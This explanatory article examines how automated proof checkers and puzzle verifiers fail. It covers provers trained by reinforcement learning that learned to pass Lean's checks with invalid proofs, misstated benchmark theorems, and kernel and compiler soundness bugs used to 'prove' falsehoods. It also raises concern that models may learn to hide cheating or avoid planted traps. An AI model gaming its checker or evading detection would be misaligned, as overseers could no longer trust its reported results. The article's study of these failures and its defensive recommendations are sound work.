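On hard problems, a few false acceptances through a rare loophole are enough to produce numbers like these. The unguided method wrote about 21,000 proofs, making 32 attempts at each of 659 problems. Invalid proofs for four problems made up almost a third of its apparent successes.

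Tree search produced more invalid solutions than unguided sampling, but also more valid ones. At 128 attempts, the share of solutions that were invalid was nearly identical for the two methods. The difference at 32 attempts could easily be due to chance, since the counts are small and each comes from a single run.

Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the invalid proofs to the search procedure, though they say it could increase their number if the model already produces them. The reward design supports this view, because an invalid proof raises the reward of its branch only after Lean has accepted it. Lean's reward therefore cannot have steered the search to the first invalid proof for a problem. It could then draw the remaining attempts towards that branch and away from a valid proof elsewhere. The experiment also can't rule out that the critic or the plans made invalid proofs more likely.

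Neither Goedel-Prover-V2-8B nor the Kimina prover produced any such proof on the four benchmarks, which included two sets of physics problems. DeepSeek's prover produced them only on PutnamBench. So the problem depends on the generator as well as the checker, as did the rate at which wrong programs passed unit tests.

These were small provers, and stronger systems have now almost finished the benchmark. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* solved 668 of 672 PutnamBench problems.

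### The apply? fault

DeepSeek's prover had produced invalid proofs before. Ren and colleagues reported in 2025 that the 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 Putnam problems that the 671-billion-parameter model missed. They described this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The smaller model's proofs often used functions such as `Cardinal.toNat`, which turns a cardinal number (the size of a set) into an ordinary whole number.

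In a forum discussion titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), readers soon noticed that two of the printed proofs didn't seem to prove anything. Both used `apply?`, a tactic that helps people write proofs by searching Lean's library for results that might help and printing suggestions. If none of the suggestions completes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` so that the user can keep working. Lean would normally warn about the `sorry`.

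Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, explains why Lean 4.9, the version Ren and colleagues used, gave no warning. `apply?` inserted a special kind of `sorry` meant for places where Lean has already shown an error message, but Lean had not shown one. The cardinal functions could then cause a technical error about types. Because of the special `sorry`, Lean suppressed this error message, but it still stopped processing the theorem, so it never added the theorem to its records or had the kernel check it.

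Lean reported no errors or warnings for the resulting file. Zhu used this method to write an apparent two-line proof of a contradiction. The mistake was to treat the absence of an error message as proof that the kernel had accepted the theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and no later proof could use the missing theorem.

The model probably learned the trick in training. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 to every proof that passed the check, so it would have reinforced any invalid proof that passed. This would also explain why the invalid proofs appear in Vamshi and Yang's unguided sampling, where there was no search to favor them.

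In Ren and colleagues' own results, the smaller model without written reasoning solved 11 Putnam problems at 32 attempts, 15 at 128 and 23 at 1,024. The larger model solved only 9, 11 and 16 in the same mode, although it beat the smaller one on miniF2F at every budget. The smaller model's growing lead on the harder Putnam problems was a warning sign that it might have found a loophole.

The main results held up well. Forum users found one proof that relied on the fault among the 439 miniF2F proofs DeepSeek released. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that the larger model solved 47 PutnamBench problems, compared with 49 in the original paper.

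Vamshi and Yang attribute their invalid proofs to the same fault, but this is doubtful. They used Lean 4.15, and the missing messages had returned in version 4.13. In the discussion that Zhu started, a Lean developer ran a small example in version 4.15 and got the usual warning about `sorry`. The invalid proof that Vamshi and Yang print is an attempt at induction, with `apply?` at the difficult step, and contains no cardinal functions. Lean may well have issued a warning that their checking software missed.

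### Checking the axioms and the statement

An axiom audit works in either case because it doesn't rely on warnings. According to Lean's documentation, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. If the list also includes `sorryAx`, something is missing from the proof, whichever tactic introduced that axiom.

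Rute (2025) notes in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that in Lean 4.9 the same command exposes the invalid proofs differently, by reporting that the theorem doesn't exist. Rute also recommends lean4checker, which runs stored theorems through the kernel again. This is normally a stricter test, but on its own it would have missed the `apply?` fault because there was no stored theorem to check.

The axiom list can be wrong too. Forum users found that Lean 4.19 could report no axioms for a theorem that used `sorry`, although it still showed an error message. An evaluator who required an error-free file, a theorem that exists and no axioms beyond the standard three would have caught both faults.

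Even a correct axiom list doesn't guarantee that the model proved the intended theorem. One forum user redefined the square-root symbol so that it left numbers unchanged, and Lean then accepted an axiom-free proof that √2 = 2. SafeVerify, a tool that also came up in a discussion started by Wieser (2025), compares the finished theorem with the original statement, so it rejected the proof.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) builds a similar comparison into the training of a 560-billion-parameter prover. Each proof first gets a verdict of FAIL if it contains an error, SORRY if part of it is missing, or PASS if it compiles completely. A second program then converts the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure, and checks that the theorem has not changed.

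This is meant to block proofs that alter the theorem or its conditions, add new axioms, or change the surrounding code so that the same words mean something else. Only proofs that pass both checks enter the training data, so the model doesn't learn from these false successes. The finished prover, released in March 2026, solved 97.1% of miniF2F's test problems within 72 attempts and 41.5% of PutnamBench within 220.

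Comparing syntax trees would not have exposed the `apply?` proofs, because those proofs left the theorem unchanged. To catch them, the LongCat team's system depends on the SORRY verdict, which is only as reliable as the software that detects a hidden `sorry`. An axiom audit catches a hidden `sorry` that this software misses, but it would pass altered theorems, which the syntax tree comparison catches.

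## What a proof checker does not check

Comparing a finished theorem with the original statement shows whether the prover changed the theorem, but not whether the original statement was wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem from its source to the published score and marks the one point where the kernel gives a guarantee. This table does the same for the equation from the previous section.

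| Stage | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in words | Solve 3(x + 2) = x + 10 | The source contains a misprint or a false claim |
| Formal statement | If x is real and 3(x + 2) = x + 10, then x = 2 | The statement means something different from the problem |
| Proof | `linarith` | A step is invalid, and **the kernel rejects it** |
| Reported score | 1 of 1 solved | The evaluation software misreads Lean's output or allows extra axioms |

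Even this small formal statement doesn't quite match the problem. Proving it would show that no number except 2 can solve the equation, but not that 2 is a solution. The mismatch is harmless here because 2 does satisfy the equation.

Suppose a misprint turns the right-hand side into 3x + 10. The equation 3(x + 2) = 3x + 10 has no solution, yet the theorem "if 3(x + 2) = 3x + 10, then x = 2" is true, because anything follows from an assumption that can't hold. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuous*. Lean's kernel would correctly accept a proof of it, and also a proof that the same equation implies x = 5.

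An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, included a formal statement whose assumptions contradicted each other. The problem concerned an infinite repeating word with minimal period N. The formal statement assumed that the word did not repeat with any period smaller than N, including 0. But every word repeats with period 0, since shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. A prover could therefore use `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with `False`, and finish the proof almost at once from the contradiction. The benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

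### A subtraction that reversed a theorem

A misstatement can also make a problem impossible. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. Problem 5164 in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, went wrong for this reason.

In this problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to find how the two sets are related. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N.

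The formal statement used natural numbers throughout. Lean works out b² − 4b first and gets 0 whenever the true result is negative.

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} either way, but N has changed from {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …} to {5, 10, 17, …}, so it no longer contains 2. N is now a proper subset of M, the reverse of the relation to be proved, so no prover can solve the problem.

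### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such faults and ran them on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Including ports and corrected editions, the programs covered 13 versions and about 10,000 problems. They reported 4,833 findings and produced a machine-checked certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem, for 398 of them.

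Neither number is an error rate. The audit counted several versions of the same benchmark separately, and most of its findings are warnings about patterns that may be harmless, such as dividing by a term without an explicit guarantee that it isn't zero.

The certified defects also differ in kind. ProverBench has 208 of the 398, although it contains only 325 problems, and the programs flagged 199 uses of axioms there. If a benchmark file declares a problem as an axiom, Lean assumes it is true, and a prover can "solve" the problem by citing the axiom. An evaluator can fix this without changing the mathematics. FormalMath had 141 certified defects, about one for every 40 problems.

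The programs can't detect when a sensible theorem isn't the intended one. Harmonic's edition of miniF2F had no certified defects, but one of its problems left out most of the original's content. The original defines a new operation, a ∗ b = a^b + b^a, and the task is to prove that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. In Harmonic's version, the task is only to prove that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

Correcting the statements raised some prover scores and lowered others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable, so both provers they tested scored zero. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, repairing statements that were weaker than the original problems lowered the pass rates. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so a total score can look plausible even when individual problems are misstated.

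It isn't always obvious whether an error makes a theorem easier or harder to prove. The paper groups missing assumptions with the errors that make a theorem easier, but a prover with fewer assumptions has less to work with. The paper's main example is a linear-algebra exercise that omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. The paper calls this condition necessary, but the omission was harmless because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions.

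### Why search finds the easy reading

A mathematician who reads "minimal period N" has the real problem in mind and is unlikely to try a period of 0. A prover works from the formal statement, and the search stops at the first proof Lean accepts. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of finding the contradiction, the chance that at least one finds it is 48% with 32 attempts and 99% with 256.

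As with verifier errors, faulty statements matter most when the intended problems are very hard. A collection of 1,000 open problems might contain ten with a loophole like this one. The other 990 are faithful, and each attempt at one of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With 256 attempts per problem, the search should prove about ten of the faulty statements and two or three of the faithful ones. About 80% of the apparent successes would be worthless, even though only 1% of the statements were faulty and Lean checked every proof correctly.

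Similarly, Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, an open question, that was weaker than Paul Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the mistake in the formal statement went unnoticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

A written proof may also not match its Lean version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the Lean proof that accompanied it. The formal theorem doesn't depend on the written argument, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the result among theorems that people or machines have formalised. But a model that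 translates a proof into Lean can replace a step that fails with one that works, so Lean's acceptance is weak evidence that the written proof is correct.

The same question applies to much larger releases. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three of the papers without Lean code, which suggests that formal checking is worthwhile. Still, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

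### When the kernel was wrong

In all of these cases the kernel worked correctly, but it failed on an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published on July 25, 2026. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1 eventually. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and *nanoda*, an independently written kernel, accepted it.

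Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). To check certain nested data types, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. Some parameters dropped out of that auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. An ill-formed expression as one of those parameters could let someone prove a contradiction, and from that any statement.

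Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression. The disproof bypassed the front end using *metaprogramming*, which lets a Lean file run code that builds definitions and passes them directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the neglected position, but it had an unrelated gap, and the disproof used an expression that got past both programs. A fix for nanoda's gap came out about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so only an out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

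On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August 10, lists five definite soundness bugs, including these two, and one possible bug. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, could also defeat *comparator*, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

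In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a different weakness. Lean has a tactic called `native_decide` that settles a question by running compiled code. This is fast, but the proof then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. For one extreme input, the compiled version of a text-handling function gave a different answer from the function's logical definition. This contradiction allowed a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem to pass Lean's check.

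Trail of Bits found the problem while using GPT-5.6 for code review. It stresses that the kernel was not at fault, and an axiom audit shows the dependence on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

Ordinary provers use `native_decide` too. GasStationManager (2025), a forum user, reports in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that it appeared in 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions. In one the user examined, the tactic only counted the members of a small set. That isn't cheating, but an evaluator who accepts such proofs has to trust the compiler.

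There seems to be no documented case of a prover finding a kernel bug during an ordinary proof search. Hulin, Kumar and the Trail of Bits team were people working with AI tools, and Lean's own notes describe the Collatz disproof as a demonstration of the bug. The closest known case is DeepSeek's prover exploiting the `apply?` fault, which was in the software around the kernel. Rute wrote in December 2025, in the discussion Wieser started, that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks, but this was before the bugs of 2026. A search limited to ordinary tactics would also be unlikely to find the Collatz bug by accident, because triggering it required metaprogramming.

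### Trusted statements and several kernels

Comparator starts from a file in which the evaluator, not the prover, has stated the theorem. The prover's code runs in a sandbox that outputs only a plain data file containing the finished theorem and proof. Comparator checks that this theorem matches the evaluator's and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then passes the proof to a kernel. Since the data file contains no runnable code, the prover's metaprograms can't interfere with these checks.

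This blocks altered theorems, hidden uses of `sorry` and unapproved uses of `native_decide`. It didn't block the Collatz disproof, because the ill-formed expression was still in the exported data. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore urged anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Lean has since made it easier to use several kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. A stricter setting runs four additional kernels, including nanoda. One of the new ones, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts contradictory mathematics, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision.

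A fault in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche work incorrectly. To guard against this, the developers also translated it into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same fault.

The number of kernels matters less than how different they are. Another kernel, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Someone trying to fool two kernels can also look for an invalid proof that both accept, so multiplying their individual failure rates would greatly understate the chance that both fail.

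Paulson (2026), a creator of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of the approach. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error the main kernel missed. He also argues that systems like Lean, which store complete proofs for rechecking, end up with overcomplicated kernels. De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the Collatz case, because the disproof needed two separate bugs. De Moura's reading seems better here, since the current nanoda no longer had the gap that the disproof relied on. But Paulson's complaint about complexity fits the case well, because the kernel's bug was in one of its more complicated parts.

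Checking a proof with more kernels will not reveal that the formal statement is wrong. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal statement in effect required p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. Lean's natural-number subtraction gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formal statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it was a valid proof of the formal statement.

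Somebody still has to read the trusted statement. Models can help narrow down what needs reading, but they raise many false alarms. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 benchmark problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

### Planting false theorems

Known-false statements can test both Lean checkers and graders of natural-language proofs. GasStationManager proposed mixing them into a prover's training problems, so that if the checker accepted a proof of one, it would reveal a fault in the checker or the software around it.

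Exposing a loophole by planting false theorems may take many of them. If a loophole works on one theorem in 1,000, a set of 100 false theorems has only about a 10% chance of exposing it, even if the prover uses the loophole whenever it can. About 3,000 would give a 95% chance.

In the same discussion, Rute added that a language model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false, so the planted theorems have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard every model that sets off an alarm, they may be left with models that have learned to avoid the traps.

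A variant is to plant a theorem together with its negation and see whether the prover "proves" both. A similar test could catch some misstatements, because if a prover can derive both a conclusion and its negation from the same assumptions, and the checker is sound, the assumptions contradict each other. This test would have exposed the CombiBench problem about repeating words, but not the false version of Goldbach's conjecture, whose assumptions are consistent.

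### A bet on expert scrutiny

In September 2026, two formal-verification specialists bet $256 on whether experts would overlook a flaw in an AI-generated Lean proof. For the "yes" side to win, someone must post the proof within a year, and it must prove a significant result and pass comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it, and the flaw, either a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean, must take at least 48 hours to be discovered.

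The specialist betting "yes" expects AI companies to train heavily on Lean because a program can score the proofs. Reinforcement learning has often produced models that cheat, and more capable models should be better at hiding it. The specialist also says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them or discovered some when models gamed their rewards.

The specialist betting "no", who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more bugs and more cheating. The bettors disagree about whether the cheating would survive inspection. Exploits tend to be brittle. For instance, writing out the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error before it reaches the kernel. The commands needed to subvert Lean are also distinctive enough to search for, and experts can examine an exported proof without running any of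 the prover's code.

These are good reasons to expect that experts would quickly find a kernel exploit once they suspected one. They are much weaker reasons to expect that experts would catch a misstatement, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem contains no malformed definitions or suspicious commands. The specialist betting "no" admits to having considered misstatements only lightly.

The difficulty of spotting a misstatement depends more on the statement than on the length of the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, but the theorem's statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it in minutes. The statement of a result in a newer field might depend on dozens of definitions that a model wrote for it, and an error in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

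## Logic puzzles with rule checkers and with model judges

The rules of a logic puzzle are simple, so a short program can check a finished solution exactly. A language model can also judge the solution by reading it, so puzzles allow a direct comparison between an exact checker and a fallible judge.

This example comes from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in separate houses, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Each has a different drink (milk, tea or water) and a different hobby (cooking, gardening or photography).

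1. Arnold doesn't live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer doesn't live in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker doesn't live in house 2.

Clue 4 rules out house 1 for the milk drinker and clue 6 rules out house 2, so Eric lives in house 3 and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold can't be in house 1, so he is the cook, and Peter lives in house 1.

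A step-level verifier could test a step for *consistency* (it doesn't contradict the steps accepted so far), *entailment* (it follows from the clues) or *solvability* (the position after the step can still lead to a solution). The same step can pass one of these tests and fail another.

| Step | Consistent | Entailed | Still solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric lives in house 3 (as the first step) | yes | yes | yes |
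| Arnold lives in house 3 (as the first step) | yes | no | no |
| Eric lives in house 3 (after placing Arnold there) | no | yes | no |

Placing Arnold in house 3 is wrong, but it contradicts no earlier step and respects clue 1. Once a consistency checker accepts this placement, it will reject the true claim about Eric.

When a puzzle has exactly one solution, entailment (whether a step follows from the clues) and solvability (whether the puzzle can still be solved after it) agree on every step from a correct position, because anything true of the only solution follows from the clues. They can differ when there are several solutions. In graph colouring, for instance, linked points must get different colours. Colouring the first point red doesn't follow from the rules, but it leaves the puzzle solvable because the colours are interchangeable.

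### A checker that tests only consistency

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a step-level verifier that tests grid-puzzle steps for consistency. The model makes one claim at a time, such as "Arnold, house, 3" or "Eric, house, not 2". A program called a *constraint propagator* keeps a list of the values still possible for each person and attribute. When it accepts a value for one person, it removes that value from everyone else's list, then fills in any entry with only one value left. If a claim would leave an entry with no possible values, the program reports a contradiction and the model has to revise the claim.

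The program works from the model's claims, not the clues, so it can accept a made-up claim that happens to be consistent, as Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model places Arnold in house 3, then correctly works out from clues 2 and 6 that Eric isn't in house 2. The program fills in the rest, with Eric in house 1 and Peter in house 2. All three people are in the wrong house, although only one claim was false. The published algorithm cannot withdraw an accepted claim, and it returns the finished grid without testing it against the clues.

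In a second version, the program also gives guidance after each accepted claim by identifying the undecided entry with the fewest possible values and listing those values. The next table shows how many puzzles Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, solved with each version.

| Puzzles | Checking only | Checking and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-made grid puzzles | 12 | 14 |
| 35 puzzles from ZebraLogic | 28 | 34 |
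| 6 scheduling puzzles | 5 | 4 |

Usmanova and colleagues also tested guidance without contradiction reports on six of the hand-made puzzles, with three runs each. The model solved the puzzle in all 18 of these runs, compared with 72% of runs with checking but no guidance. In the failed runs, it repeated itself without making progress. In the guided runs, it never made a contradictory claim, so the checker had nothing to reject.

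This experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a step-level verifier catches errors. The program mostly helped by keeping track of the possibilities and pointing to the next one, though it sometimes also revealed the answer. In the printed example, two of the four hints list only one value. One of these, that Alice's pet must be a cat, doesn't follow from the claims shown. Either the shortened example leaves out some claims, or the program had information from the clues after all.

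The samples are also tiny. Guidance gained two puzzles out of 14 and lost one out of six, and either difference could easily be due to chance. The ZebraLogic result is better evidence that guidance helps.

The reported advantage over ordinary prompting is not credible. According to the paper, Haiku solved none of the 35 ZebraLogic puzzles without the propagator, whether or not it reasoned step by step. But 18 of these puzzles had only two houses and 8 or 16 possible grids each, so random guessing would solve one or two of them on average. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B solved 39% of the small puzzles, a group that includes most of the sizes used here.

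The most likely cause of these zeros is the software that reads the answers. A note in the paper attributes similar zeros for Claude Sonnet, a larger model, to a parser that missed its wordier answers. This fault doesn't affect the comparison between the two SymStep versions, because their answers come directly from the propagator.

### GPT-4 judging its own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared an exact checker with a model that judges its own answers. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The graph-colouring problems used small graphs. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same task with unrelated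 words.

In one set-up, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, GPT-4 got the same question repeatedly, with no feedback, until an exact checker accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Exact checker, 15 tries | Exact checker, 25 tries |
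|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 9 | 14 |

Self-judging lowered the score on three of the four tasks, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions and ended up with worse ones. In a separate test, it rejected 96% of correct colourings and accepted 6.5% of wrong ones. If 16% of its colourings are correct, as in the first column, only about 11% of those it accepts would be correct, which is worse than picking at random.

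GPT-4 was a more useful judge on Game of 24, where it accepted 79% of correct expressions and 10% of wrong ones. At those rates, about 29% of the accepted expressions would be correct, compared with 5% of all expressions.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and an exact checker, and that detailed feedback adds little. The results on three of the tasks fit this conclusion, but on Blocksworld GPT-4 scored 87% when told the first error in its plan and 60% when told only that the plan was wrong.

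Blocksworld also stands out in *CORE*, which tested two generators. Self-revision beat a majority vote among eight answers on Blocksworld by 7 points with one generator and 5 with the other. On Game of 24, it lost to the vote by 3 points with both.

GPT-4's results are now mainly of historical interest. No one seems to have rerun the same loop with a reasoning model, but such models solve similar puzzles far more often. In *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 54% of Game of 24 problems and 78% of graph colourings, while GPT-4o solved 15% and 8%.

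### Judging whether a position is still solvable

Chen and colleagues also tested how well models judge solvability. For each puzzle, they built a tree of the positions that a solver can reach one move at a time, and labelled a position solvable if some branch below it ends in a solution. Models then judged 500 positions of each puzzle type, a task on which guessing would give 50%.

| Puzzle | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1 |
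|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 52.4% | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| Graph colouring | 56.4% | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| Game of 24 | 82.6% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Grid puzzles | 52.4% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The two reasoning models were far better than GPT-4o, especially where the judge has to look many moves ahead. When o1 failed, it most often misread the information it had. For example, it treated Joey's cake and the $125 cake as the same cake, although they were different according to one clue.

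Accuracy combines a judge's false positives and false negatives into one figure. The rates below follow from the precision and recall that Chen and colleagues report for Sudoku, assuming half the positions were solvable.

| Judge | Dead ends passed | Solvable positions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 13% | 48% |
| o1 | 27% | 11% |

When the solver can backtrack and has an exact final check, the harmful error is rejecting solvable positions, as in Phua and colleagues' 3-SAT experiment. If o1 rejects each solvable position with 11% probability, independently of the others, it accepts every position along a particular 20-decision solution path only about 9% of the time. With Gemini's 48% rejection rate, this almost never happens.

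GPT-4o, the least accurate judge, would be the least likely to discard the path, which would survive about 72% of the time. But it passes almost every dead end, so it would be nearly useless for reducing the search.

These survival rates are rough. Successive positions in a Sudoku are very similar, so a judge that gets one right will probably get the next one right. Both reasoning models are also early ones, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes on puzzles of this size.

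### More samples, with and without an exact check

If a program tests finished grids against every clue, it rejects every wrong one, so extra samples can only help find a correct answer, and their only drawback is the compute they use.

Lin and colleagues measured how much drawing up to 128 samples per puzzle raised the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles solved. They chose among the samples with the answer key, a majority vote or a reward model.

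| Generator and number of samples | Answer key | Majority vote | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 32 | 60.3 | 38.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o, 128 | 69.1 | 37.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini, 32 | 42.7 | 24.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 128 | 51.2 | 25.0 | not tested |

With one sample, GPT-4o solved 31.7% and GPT-4o-mini 20.1%. The answer-key column shows coverage. A clue checker would achieve the same result without the key, because each puzzle's correct grid is the only one that satisfies every clue.

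The reward model captured very little of the available gain. On the smallest puzzles, its choice among 32 samples was slightly less accurate than a single GPT-4o answer (77.8% against 80.0%). The reward model was a general-purpose one for rating chat responses, so a verifier trained on puzzles might do much better.

Sampling has limits even with perfect selection. Going from 32 to 128 samples gained about 9 points, and GPT-4o's coverage on the largest puzzles was still only 7%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7% of all the puzzles with a single answer, more than GPT-4o did with 128 samples and perfect selection.

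Few studies vary the breadth of a search that relies on a learned puzzle verifier. Lin and colleagues tested a reward model, but with only one pool size, and it scored complete answers rather than individual steps. There seems to be no puzzle version of Yu and colleagues' beam-search experiments, in which a trained step-level verifier prunes increasingly large pools. Puzzles would suit such a study because a program could determine which discarded positions were still solvable.

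An exact program gives this protection only if it checks every rule. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, used a ZebraLogic checker that tests the format of a grid and whether its values are allowed, but ignores the clues. It never rejects a correct answer, but 73% and 78% of the answers it accepted from two small Qwen3 models were wrong. The smaller model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 71% of the puzzles, so a full clue check would have found far more correct answers in the same samples.

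In some puzzles, checking each step is enough to ensure a correct solution. *CORE*'s graph-colouring tests use a program that accepts a colour for a point if no linked point already has it. Once every point has a colour, the program has checked every link, so the finished colouring must be valid. The main measure in these tests is therefore the number of checks before the first solution. SymStep's propagator also checks every step, but its finished grids can be wrong because the rules it applies don't include the clues.

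### Learning the rules from corrections

A developer who has no program to check the rules may still have an expert who can point out the first wrong step in a solution. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how a verifier can learn from such corrections. The verifier starts with n candidate sets of rules, one of which is right, and discards those that the expert's corrections rule out.

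If the verifier starts with n candidates and follows the majority of those remaining, it makes at most log₂ n mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For 1,000 candidates, the limit is nine. But some of these mistakes may be accepting wrong steps. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only when all the remaining candidates do, and in the worst case it rejects n − 1 correct steps, or 999 for 1,000 candidates.

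The worst case is a puzzle with exactly one forbidden sequence of steps, which the verifier has not been given. A verifier that may never accept a wrong solution must reject every sequence that could be the forbidden one until the expert confirms it is allowed. If the verifier may accept one wrong solution, it can accept everything until the expert identifies the forbidden sequence, so it makes only one mistake in total.

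Puzzles with fixed legal moves are much easier to learn. Balcan and colleagues use a river-crossing puzzle, in which a farmer must ferry items across a river without leaving certain ones alone together. The verifier accepts only moves on its list of legal ones, so it never accepts an illegal move, and it adds a move to the list each time the expert corrects a false rejection. The classic version with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage has 20 legal moves, counting both directions, so the verifier makes at most 20 false rejections.

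This guarantee holds for any sequence of attempts, including attempts that a search has selected because the verifier is likely to misjudge them. The guarantee requires the true rules to be among the candidates and the expert to be right every time. Ordinary PRMs have no such guarantee.

A legal move may still be useless. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, the farmer can row the goat back and forth forever. Balcan and colleagues therefore assume, in analysing how a verifier improves a generator, that a correct step also makes progress. Under that assumption, a verifier can greatly reduce the sampling needed. A generator with a 50% chance of writing each step correctly completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier checking each step, it needs about two tries per step, or 40 in total.

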